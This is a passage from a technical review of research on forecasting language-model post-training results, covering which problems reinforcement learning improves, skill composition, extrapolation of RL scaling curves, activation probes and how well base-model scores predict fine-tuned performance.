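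Different token limits may exaggerate the contrast. R1-Distill and its descendants could write up to 31,744 tokens per answer, but the Qwen2.5-Math models could write only 3,072, so a problem that needs a long solution could improve on one base and not the other. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that the limit had a large effect when comparing R1-Distill with DeepScaleR, one of the models trained from it. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's pass@1 was 19 points higher, mainly because R1-Distill hit the limit in 31% of its answers. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the difference was 8 points.

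### What can be measured beforehand

Duan tested the signals that developers commonly use to choose training problems. Some measure the probability that the base model assigns to a correct solution written by a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the average gain across the problems that the larger model solved.

| Signal | R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math |
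|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Log-probability of a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All signals combined | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Of these signals, the larger model's success rate best predicted the gains on both models, although it does not measure the base model itself. It explained 30% of the explainable variance in gains on R1-Distill and 24% on Qwen2.5-Math. Combining the signals did not improve on its predictions, so they probably carry much the same information.

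The same signals explain 54% and 58% of the explainable variance in final accuracy, about twice the share they explain for gains. The difference is easiest to see with the base model's success rate alone, shown here for the eight runs on R1-Distill.

| Base success rate | Problems | Correlation with final accuracy | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 156 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10% to 50% | 192 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
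| Over 50% | 543 | 0.90 | −0.79 |

Predictions of final accuracy score higher than predictions of gain because final accuracy includes what the model could already do. Among problems that the base model usually solves, the base success rate has a strong negative correlation with gain, because their success rates can't rise much further. Gain is final accuracy minus the base success rate, so once the base rate is known, a prediction of either one is off by the same number of points.

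### Why the first run is the hardest to forecast

If different runs from one base model improve on similar problems, an existing run should help predict a new one. Duan held out each of the eighteen runs in turn and predicted its gains from those of a single checkpoint in another family.

| Predictor of a new run's gains | R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| One existing checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.34 |
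| Best base-model signal | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| All advance signals combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The existing checkpoint beat the best base-model signal on 17 of the 18 runs, but part of its lead came from the shared estimate of the base success rate. With separate base samples, the checkpoint's correlation fell to 0.37 on R1-Distill and 0.28 on Qwen2.5-Math. The larger model reached 0.28 and 0.21 respectively, and the best base-model signal also reached 0.28 on R1-Distill. The checkpoint was still the best predictor on both, and using it takes only a few dozen attempts per problem from two models.

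A newly pretrained model has no such checkpoint. Runs from an older base model are a poor substitute, judging by the correlation of 0.25 between the two bases, so the developer has only the signals that explain 24% to 30% of the explainable variance. The first post-training run is therefore the hardest to forecast problem by problem.

A short trial run might show which problems further training will fix. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 512 mathematics problems and used the result to estimate success rates on a pool of 2,048. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the success rates late in a full run on the whole pool. However, final accuracy is the easier target to forecast, and both runs used the same recipe. Zhou and colleagues also found that, among problems with equal starting success rates, training on those that had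 improved most in the trial gave better results on separate benchmarks.

Duan's findings come from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and mathematics problems with checkable answers. They don't show whether runs agree as closely for much larger models, or for abilities that a program cannot grade.

### Equal success rates, opposite outcomes

Two problems that a model solves equally often before further training can have very different success rates afterward. Yang found that R1-Distill solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL, a model trained from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sampling luck does not explain the difference, because splitting ProRL's attempts into two halves gave 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem and zero in both halves on the second.

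Yang's explanation is that the result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right response 10% of the time on two problems. On the first, its errors are spread over 90 different responses with a probability of 1% each. On the second, it gives the same wrong response 90% of the time. If training sharpens the model's distribution over responses, for example by squaring every probability and rescaling, the right response rises to 53% on the first problem and falls to 1.2% on the second. The reward then multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on both problems, which may not be enough to offset the fall on the second.

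This matches what Yang saw on the 2% to 3% of the base model's solved problems that trained models no longer solved. The trained models finished their answers normally but kept arriving at one wrong answer, often the base model's own most common error. None of the signals that Duan tested measures how concentrated the wrong answers are, which could explain some of what those signals fail to predict.

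Training can also be slow on a problem even when the model finds correct answers to it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examined problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Of those that produced any correct answers during training and fell consistently into one group, roughly half were still solved less than 10% of the time at the end. Their correct answers were no less probable under the initial model than correct answers to other problems, and ensuring that every problem contributed one correct answer per batch did not close the gap in success rate.

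Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smallest model and found that the success rate on the "unlearnable" problems still rose, by 4.2 points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 points for the learnable ones. Slow learning is still a problem for forecasts on a fixed budget, and neither the success rate nor the likelihood of a correct answer predicted it.

### When the model never produces a complete solution

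Duan's main analysis leaves out problems that the base model never solved. On these problems, reinforcement learning initially has no reward to learn from, and pass@k is zero whether the model is close to a solution or far from one. Qu therefore proposes a separate measurement of the component skills.

The first measurement, full-solution support, is pass@k on whole problems at the largest practical k, used as a proxy for coverage. The second, primitive coverage, tests each step of a solution separately. The tester gives the model the correct intermediate result, names the operation to perform, and records how often the model gets it right. The score is the lowest success rate among the required skills, since one unreliable step can block the whole solution. Together, the two measurements define four regions.

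| Whole problems | Component skills | Region | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Amplification | Reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent |
| Low | High | Composition-limited | It helps only if the model sometimes assembles a whole solution |
| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | The model probably needs more supervised training or mid-training first |
| High | Low | Diagnostic mismatch | The skill tests or the list of skills may be wrong |

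Qu tested the idea on the digit puzzles from the previous section. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, so F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. Each puzzle combined two to four operations and used both F and G. The table shows pass@1 on new puzzles before and after GRPO, in per cent.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
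|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

The three models trained on F and G separately performed both operations almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma, had already solved a few of the training puzzles before reinforcement learning began. Knowing both operations was therefore not enough, but it reduced the training needed to combine them. After training on 100 combined examples, all three models that knew both operations produced some complete solutions, while the models that knew only F produced none.

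The skill test could also mislead. After 300 combined examples, the models that had started with F alone still hardly ever performed G by itself, but they used G correctly inside some complete solutions and improved by 17 to 39 points. Someone forecasting from the skill test would have classified them as acquisition-limited. Qu accepts that the experiments do not yet show that component skills predict anything beyond what whole-problem success predicts.

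Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give a reason why whole solutions matter so much. Suppose a useful step appears in a share p of the model's attempts, and attempts that include it succeed more often than those that don't, by a margin d. The step is then more common among rewarded attempts than among all attempts, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)d. If the model never takes the step, p is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. In their experiments on text puzzles, when they withheld a skill from reinforcement learning, only examples that combined it with other skills repaired the deficit, while practice on the skill alone did not.

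*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by He, Li and colleagues (2026), reports the same asymmetry in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, did little to improve performance on tasks that chained several operations, while training on the chained tasks improved performance on both kinds.

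### When reinforcement learning combines skills

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a case where models did learn to combine skills they had acquired separately. They invented biographies and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. Some questions required recalling facts from training, others required reading facts in the prompt, and the target questions required both. For example, to name the occupation of a new chief magazine editor's business partner, the model had to read who the editor was in the prompt, then recall the partner and the partner's occupation from training.

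After supervised fine-tuning on the two separate skills, the model correctly answered 35% of the combined questions that followed familiar patterns and 24% of those that used a type of relationship absent from the training questions. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions raised these scores to 73% and 51%. Other checkpoints, fine-tuned directly on a small share of the combined questions, started with similar scores but gained almost nothing from the same reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with only one of the two skills started lower but still gained more than those fine-tuned directly on combined questions.

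Different starting points may explain why this seems to contradict Qu's finding that separate skills were not enough. Cheng and colleagues' model could already answer a quarter to a third of the combined questions correctly, so GRPO had plenty of correct answers to reinforce. Training also seems to have done more than make those answers more frequent, because the trained model stayed well ahead of its supervised version even with 512 attempts per question.

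The advantage of learning the skills separately was less general than the Qwen results suggest. On Llama-3.2-1B, the checkpoint fine-tuned directly on combined questions rose from 51% to 84% on familiar patterns, while the one that had learned the skills separately finished at 75%. On unfamiliar relationships, the directly fine-tuned checkpoint finished at only 17%, compared with 37% for the other.

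Models with equal scores can also fail for different reasons. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic puzzles that ask either for the result of a series of operations or for the unknown starting number. They taught one group of models to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to use either method at random. All three groups scored about 80% on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forwards group reached about 60% on long puzzles, the backwards group about 50%, and the mixed group at least 95%. The mixed group had been failing because it often picked the wrong method, which reinforcement learning could correct. The other groups had learned only one method and hardly improved on the type of puzzle it did not suit.

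Cheng and colleagues also followed a single supervised run to see when the potential for later gains appeared. They saved checkpoints after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps of training on the two separate skills, then ran reinforcement learning from each. Between the first two checkpoints, the supervised score on combined questions rose only moderately, but the score after reinforcement learning rose sharply. The score after reinforcement learning peaked for the checkpoint at around 3,000 steps. A developer watching only the supervised score would have badly underestimated the benefit of the 1,000 steps between the first two checkpoints.

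By 4,000 steps the model had almost memorised its training examples, and its entropy had fallen by nearly half since step 3,000. Reinforcement learning still worked about as well as before, whereas in Aphale and Liu's overtrained programming models, low entropy coincided with poor results. The experiment covered four checkpoints and one synthetic task, which is too little to show how common such a jump is.

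## Can the first part of a reinforcement learning run be extrapolated to its end?

A developer can forecast the rest of a reinforcement learning run from its first part if the run is stable, its recipe stays fixed and its score has begun to level off. Forecasts made earlier are much less reliable, as are forecasts for benchmarks unlike the training problems. Extrapolation also costs more than the methods in earlier sections because it needs scores from partway through an expensive run. With those methods, a developer can measure pass@k on a supervised checkpoint, or apply Reflection's equations for Beam, before reinforcement learning starts.

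### Fitting a curve to half a run

The main study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the same S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that Ding and colleagues used to estimate ceilings:

score(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, R₀ is the score before the run, and C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. As before, A is the ceiling and B controls the steepness.

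Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems from their mathematics training set and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 training steps. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because early scores rose quickly and did not follow the curve. To fit the curve, they tried ceilings from 45% to 80% in half-point steps, combined each with 100 values of C_mid, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

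The table shows how far ahead they predicted. The last column, calculated from their fitted parameters, is the share of the total projected gain that the model had already made when the forecast began.

| Model | GPU-hours used for the fit | Predicted up to | Gain already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, largest run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% |
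| 8 billion parameters, standard run | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% |

In each case, the scores from the rest of the run closely followed the predicted curve. For the largest run, the fit to the first half gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%. The ceilings of three repeated runs varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so Khatri and colleagues treat two points as the margin of error.

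These forecasts were easier than they look because they all began after the curve had started to flatten. The fitted curve for the largest run rises from 93% to 98% of its total gain between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. This adds at most about three points to the score, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been fairly close.

The predicted ceiling still depended on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, score = A − D/C^B, the usual form for pretraining, to the same half of the largest run, and it gave a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

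### When two runs cross

Developers often want to know which of several runs to continue. Suppose two runs both start at 30% and have a B of 1.5. The fast run has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there in 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow run has a ceiling of 70% but needs 16,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

| GPU-hours | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 4,000 | 44.8 | 34.4 |
| 8,000 | 47.8 | 40.4 |
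| 16,000 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| 32,000 | 49.7 | 59.6 |
| 64,000 | 49.9 | 65.6 |

A team that planned to spend 32,000 GPU-hours on each run, but stopped the weaker one after 8,000, would keep the fast run because it was seven points ahead. Its final score would be ten points lower than the slow run would have reached. The team could see a warning sign before stopping the slow run, which gained six points between 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours while the fast run gained only three.

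Fitting a curve to each run would reveal the fast run's ceiling, because that run has nearly levelled off by 8,000 GPU-hours. The slow run's ceiling is much harder to estimate, because all three curves below stay within 0.2 points of its scores for the first 8,000 GPU-hours.

| Ceiling | C_mid | B | Score at 4,000 | Score at 8,000 | Score at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9,700 | 1.7 | 34.5 | 40.5 | 52.1 |
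| 70% | 16,000 | 1.5 | 34.4 | 40.4 | 59.6 |
| 100% | 27,700 | 1.4 | 34.4 | 40.5 | 68.5 |

Well before the halfway point, the score is roughly R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B, where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at the halfway point, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A low ceiling approached with less compute and a high ceiling approached with more can therefore produce almost the same early rise. Even with 16,000 sampled answers per test, as in Khatri and colleagues' work, randomness in the answers alone gives each score near 40% a standard error of up to 0.4 percentage points. Fitting many checkpoints averages out some of this noise, but the two curves would still be very hard to tell apart.

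On all three curves, the slow run is nevertheless ahead of the fast one at 32,000 GPU-hours. The team could therefore choose the right run even though it could not predict that run's final score to within 16 points.

Khatri and colleagues saw real runs cross this way. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens increased C_mid from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, but it also raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%. Larger batches had a similar effect. A forecast therefore holds only while the recipe stays the same, and a developer who raises the answer limit halfway through a run needs a new fit. This condition is hard to meet for commercial models that go through many rounds of post-training.

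The performance curves of different-sized models can cross too. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of a 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute, because the smaller model could complete more training steps.

### Other models and unfamiliar benchmarks

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the sigmoid on Qwen3-14B. They ran GRPO once on mathematics problems and once on a mix of mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to the benchmark scores from the first 200 steps, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law, under which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

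Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often nearly indistinguishable. This is because the sigmoid's slope against the logarithm of compute is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of the total gain already made. This product stays between 0.21 and 0.25 while q goes from 30% to 70%, so the middle of the curve is almost a straight line.

After step 200 the two laws' predictions diverged, and neither law predicted both runs well. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The mixed run levelled off, so the sigmoid better predicted its average score and most of its individual benchmark scores, while the log-linear law increasingly overestimated them. A developer at step 200 would have had no good way to tell from the fits which law to trust.

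Forecasts were reliable on the mathematics benchmarks but less so on programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also found that the average score across five benchmarks changed more smoothly than some of the individual scores, so an accurate forecast of the average does not guarantee an accurate forecast of any single ability.

The fitted ceilings were sometimes meaningless. For the mathematics run on the benchmark MATH-500, the fit gave a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. For the mixed run on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. The model had reached 36.7% at step 200, so it seemed to have about twelve points left to gain under the first unit and about one under the second.

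Tan and colleagues had more success with a law that sets no ceiling on accuracy below 100%. It says that the share of problems the model gets wrong is proportional to C^(−k), where k depends on the size of the model. They fitted the law to the early steps of runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and predicted the remaining steps with an R-squared above 0.99. But they scored these predictions on 500 held-out problems from the training distribution. The training barely improved programming and science scores, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

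A law without a ceiling can work while a model is still improving steadily, but developers cannot use it to predict when the improvement will stop. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which also treats reward as linear in the logarithm of compute, warns against reading that fit as evidence of unlimited improvement.

Even within mathematics, a curve may accurately predict a score other than the one a developer cares about. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while the score on problems held out from the training data kept improving. An accurate forecast of the held-out score would have been misleading about the benchmark scores.

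The sigmoid has also worked well outside ordinary mathematics training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted it to the cumulative share of problems solved during self-play, in which a model helps generate its own training problems. Refitting it without the last 30% of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. However, a cumulative share is easier to extrapolate than accuracy because it cannot fall.

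There is little evidence on agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. Khatri and colleagues left them to future work. *daVinci-Env* (2026), a study of training data for software agents, found that success on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training steps and was still rising at the end. The study did not test whether the early scores would have predicted the later ones.

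### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

Forecasts are much less accurate when they start earlier and cover runs with many different recipes. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs, including 150 reinforcement learning runs from more than 20 code repositories. They used each forecasting method to predict eight later points in a run from its first 20%.

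The study measured skill as 1 minus the ratio of the method's error to the error from repeating the last observed value. A skill of 0 means the method did no better than that baseline, and 1 means a perfect forecast. On reinforcement learning rewards, the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.43 when it also read each run's settings, description and code, and 0.33 without the description and code.

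Pretraining and fine-tuning losses, which usually fall smoothly, were easier to forecast than rewards, which are noisy. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on losses, and the best language model scored 0.66. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, likewise found that seeing the first 20% of a pretraining run reduced the error in forecasts of its remaining loss by an average of 56% across seven runs.

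Zhao and colleagues also tested whether forecasts helped in choosing which runs to continue. For pretraining, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best gave a result close to the best available. For reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than continuing whichever run was ahead at the time. Predicting that one run will overtake another is therefore harder in practice than in the invented example, where both runs followed the curve exactly.

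Some runs collapse instead of levelling off. A sigmoid with a ceiling above the starting score cannot predict this, because it can only rise. Khatri and colleagues' GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. They linked such failures to answers being cut off at the length limit, and training usually deteriorated once this happened to 10% to 15% of answers. They found the share of cut-off answers to be a reliable warning sign and recommend monitoring it. Ding and colleagues also had unstable runs that no sigmoid fitted, and for those they used the highest observed score as the ceiling.

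General warning systems have not solved this problem. Zhao and colleagues tried to tell 100 failing runs from 200 healthy ones before the failures happened. When they allowed false alarms on one in five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures. This excludes a monitor that tracked the same quantity the researchers had used to label many of the runs as failures.

### Estimating scores from internal activations

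A model's weights or internal activity may contain information that its past scores do not. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, studied groups of image classifiers whose accuracy curves crossed during training. In groups with widely varying results, dropping the models with the lowest current accuracy could lose the eventual best one. Dropping models based on final accuracy predicted partly from their weights nearly closed the gap to the best model. The study did not test language models or reinforcement learning.

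In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used internal activations to estimate benchmark scores without having the model generate answers. They first tested a checkpoint in the ordinary way to find how often it solved each question in a training set. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict that success rate from the checkpoint's activations as it read the question. They could apply the same probe to later checkpoints.

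The accuracy measure was AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model usually solves than to one it usually fails. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows how AUROC changed between the pretraining checkpoint used to train the probe and the last checkpoint.

| Model and probe | Trained at step | AUROC at that step | AUROC at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
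| Olmo 3 7B, main probe | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Olmo 3 7B, main probe | 800,000 | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Olmo 3 7B, alternative probe | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| Apertus-8B, main probe | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 |

The main probe lost little accuracy over a long stretch of training. The alternative, which learned small adjustments to the model's weights, became less useful as those weights changed. The main probe also cut the time to evaluate a base checkpoint from 47 minutes to 3.

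The probe needs the activations of each checkpoint it scores, so it can only score checkpoints that have already been trained, although Liu and colleagues describe it as forecasting future ones. It estimates a current score with less compute. During reinforcement learning, it could supply more points for a curve, but the table's tests on later checkpoints cover only pretraining.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the average score. Liu and colleagues damaged the 800,000-step Olmo checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, which lowered its actual average from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe's estimate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, so a developer relying on it would have noticed that the model had become worse but missed most of the drop. The AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

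## How much does a base model's score say about the model it will become?

A base model's score is a good guide to the finished model only when the candidates are far apart. Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of models' later scores almost perfectly when the models shared one recipe and differed only in size and length of training. Among models of one size trained in different ways, its predictions were worse than chance. Some developers now compare candidates after a short round of supervised fine-tuning instead.

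### One recipe, more or less training

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train them on puzzles where every move of the solution had to be right. The reinforcement learning experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters.

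Most of these runs stopped well before they levelled off, so the researchers fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead of a sigmoid:

score(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_ref is the fitted score at a reference amount of compute C_ref, and B is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in C. If R_ref is 40% at a C_ref of 10²⁰ operations and B is 5 points, the model should score 35% after 10¹⁹ operations.

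Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher R_ref. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.93 when the reference was 10¹⁶ operations and 0.99 when it was 10²⁰, so the loss predicted the score after a lot of reinforcement learning better than the score just before it began. B depended more on the amount of pretraining data, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84. Longer pretraining therefore led to faster gains as well as higher scores, whereas in the invented table of five checkpoints the strongest gained least.

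The researchers combined these results into one law that forecasts a score from pretraining loss, model size, number of pretraining tokens and reinforcement learning compute. When they left out one run at a time, the law predicted the missing run well, provided they supplied its actual pretraining loss. They also used the law to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model was best to 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was best.

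The correlations are so high partly because the candidates' pretraining budgets covered a thousandfold range. R_ref is a point on a fitted line, and the smaller runs probably used fewer than 10²⁰ operations, so some of the 0.99 correlation may come from the line itself. The law worked less well on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already near the maximum score.

The law forecasts only pass@1. In the larger models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 nearly flat and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining often raised it. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model was already likely to make. On hard ones, it promoted some correct moves that started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

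To check the result outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They gave 14 checkpoints the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found the same pattern. But all 14 came from a single run, in which the loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the token count would probably have ranked them about as well as the loss did.

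### Same size, different recipes

Developers often have to choose between models of the same size that differ in their data or training objective. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, studied this choice by continuing the training of a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, for up to 100 billion tokens each. The variants differed in their training objective, mix of sources, document length, or whether each document was labeled with its source.

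They fine-tuned all 50 variants on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. They then counted how often a measurement taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which of two variants would perform better afterward. There are 1,225 possible pairs, and random guessing would be right for about half of them.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
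|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it ranks models in the same order as the loss. A few-shot score is a benchmark score measured with one or more solved examples in the prompt. For comparison with earlier results, picking the right model in 77% of pairs corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.7, and 33% to roughly −0.5 (assuming normally distributed scores).

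Perplexity was right only 33% of the time, but it is still informative, since always choosing the variant with the *worse* perplexity would have been right 67% of the time. The training objectives probably explain the reversal. Ordinary perplexity measures how well a model continues a text from left to right, which is the task some variants were trained on. Others were trained to fill in missing passages, an objective that earlier work had found useful for fine-tuning. Low perplexity may therefore have favoured variants whose objective was less useful for fine-tuning.

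The few-shot results cast just as much doubt on the usual practice of testing a base model on the task of interest. When two variants were compared, the score for answering from memory did slightly worse than chance at predicting which would answer better from memory after fine-tuning. The score for answering with documents predicted this correctly for 70% of the pairs.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier on all five measurements. It was right for 73% to 75% of pairs of variants it had not seen, compared with 68% to 72% for the best single measure. When a classifier trained on one group of tasks was tested on another, its accuracy fell by at most five points. But a developer needs the fine-tuned results of dozens of variants to build one. The classifier was also least reliable for pairs that finished close together, so it is better suited to discarding weak candidates than to choosing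 among strong ones.

Individual benchmarks also vary in how well they predict later performance. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks differ dramatically in how reliably their ranking of models after pretraining holds after supervised fine-tuning.

The chess models shared one training recipe, while the 1-billion-parameter variants used many, which explains much of the conflict between the two results. All the chess models learned the same objective from the same kind of data, so the loss measured the same thing in each. Loss doesn't measure the same thing when the objectives differ, and comparing it across frontier models raises a similar problem because their data differs. The overall figures from Zeng and colleagues mix changes of objective with changes of data, so they don't show that loss would fail as a predictor if only the data changed.

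### Choosing a checkpoint within one run

Even within a single run, base scores can fail to identify the best checkpoint. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the pretraining of 801-30B-A3B (801 for short), a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its developers gave 23 checkpoints a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, which they call Tiny-SFT, and compared each checkpoint's average score on 22 base-model benchmarks with its average on 13 benchmarks after fine-tuning.

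The published rankings separate the 13 earlier checkpoints from the 10 later ones because the earlier group had two passes over the fine-tuning data and the later group had one. The table adds a comparison, calculated from the published scores, with the number of pretraining steps each checkpoint had completed.

| | Earlier checkpoints | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of base score with fine-tuned score | 0.80 | 0.44 |
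| Rank correlation of training steps with fine-tuned score | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned score of the checkpoint with the best base score | 66.2 | 71.9 |
| Best fine-tuned score | 66.8 | 72.9 |

In both groups, choosing the latest checkpoint would have given the best result. The number of training steps was a better guide than 22 benchmarks. This agrees with the chess study, which found that more pretraining helps within one recipe.

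The base scores also stopped rising while the model was still improving. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base average stayed near 61, but the fine-tuned average rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion, the base average stayed around 65 while the fine-tuned average rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A team watching only the base scores might have ended the run early or changed a training recipe that was working.

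The correlation of 0.44 understates how well base scores predict scores after fine-tuning. Nine of the ten later checkpoints had base averages within 0.7 points of each other, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation. The base and fine-tuned models were also tested on different benchmarks, and the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so some of the disagreement is noise. Choosing a checkpoint by base score would have given a fine-tuned score about one point below the best.

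A later checkpoint does not always produce a better model after fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared checkpoints taken after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning that included 1,000 safety examples, the earlier checkpoint's robustness to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, was 53%, compared with 21% for the later one. Further pretraining and mid-training improved results on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data, but not on these two tests.

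The 6.5-point difference on GPQA is less certain than it looks, because it is only about two standard errors on the main set's 448 questions. The robustness result matters more for forecasting risk, because it concerns behaviour that neither the base model's benchmark scores nor the number of training steps would have revealed.

A very small part of pretraining can make a difference that doesn't appear until preference training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained checkpoint and trained each on a different final batch of 500 million tokens, between 0.1% and 1% of the data the model had already processed. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability.

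The checkpoints then reached very different end points when given the same DPO, and also when given the same reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. Beam's two supervised checkpoints had also started level and improved at different speeds, but Beam's developers had changed the supervised examples. The checkpoints here differed only in the last stretch of pretraining, and no benchmark taken after supervised fine-tuning showed that difference. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a checkpoint was last trained on along with its scores.

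### Changing the weights to see what happens

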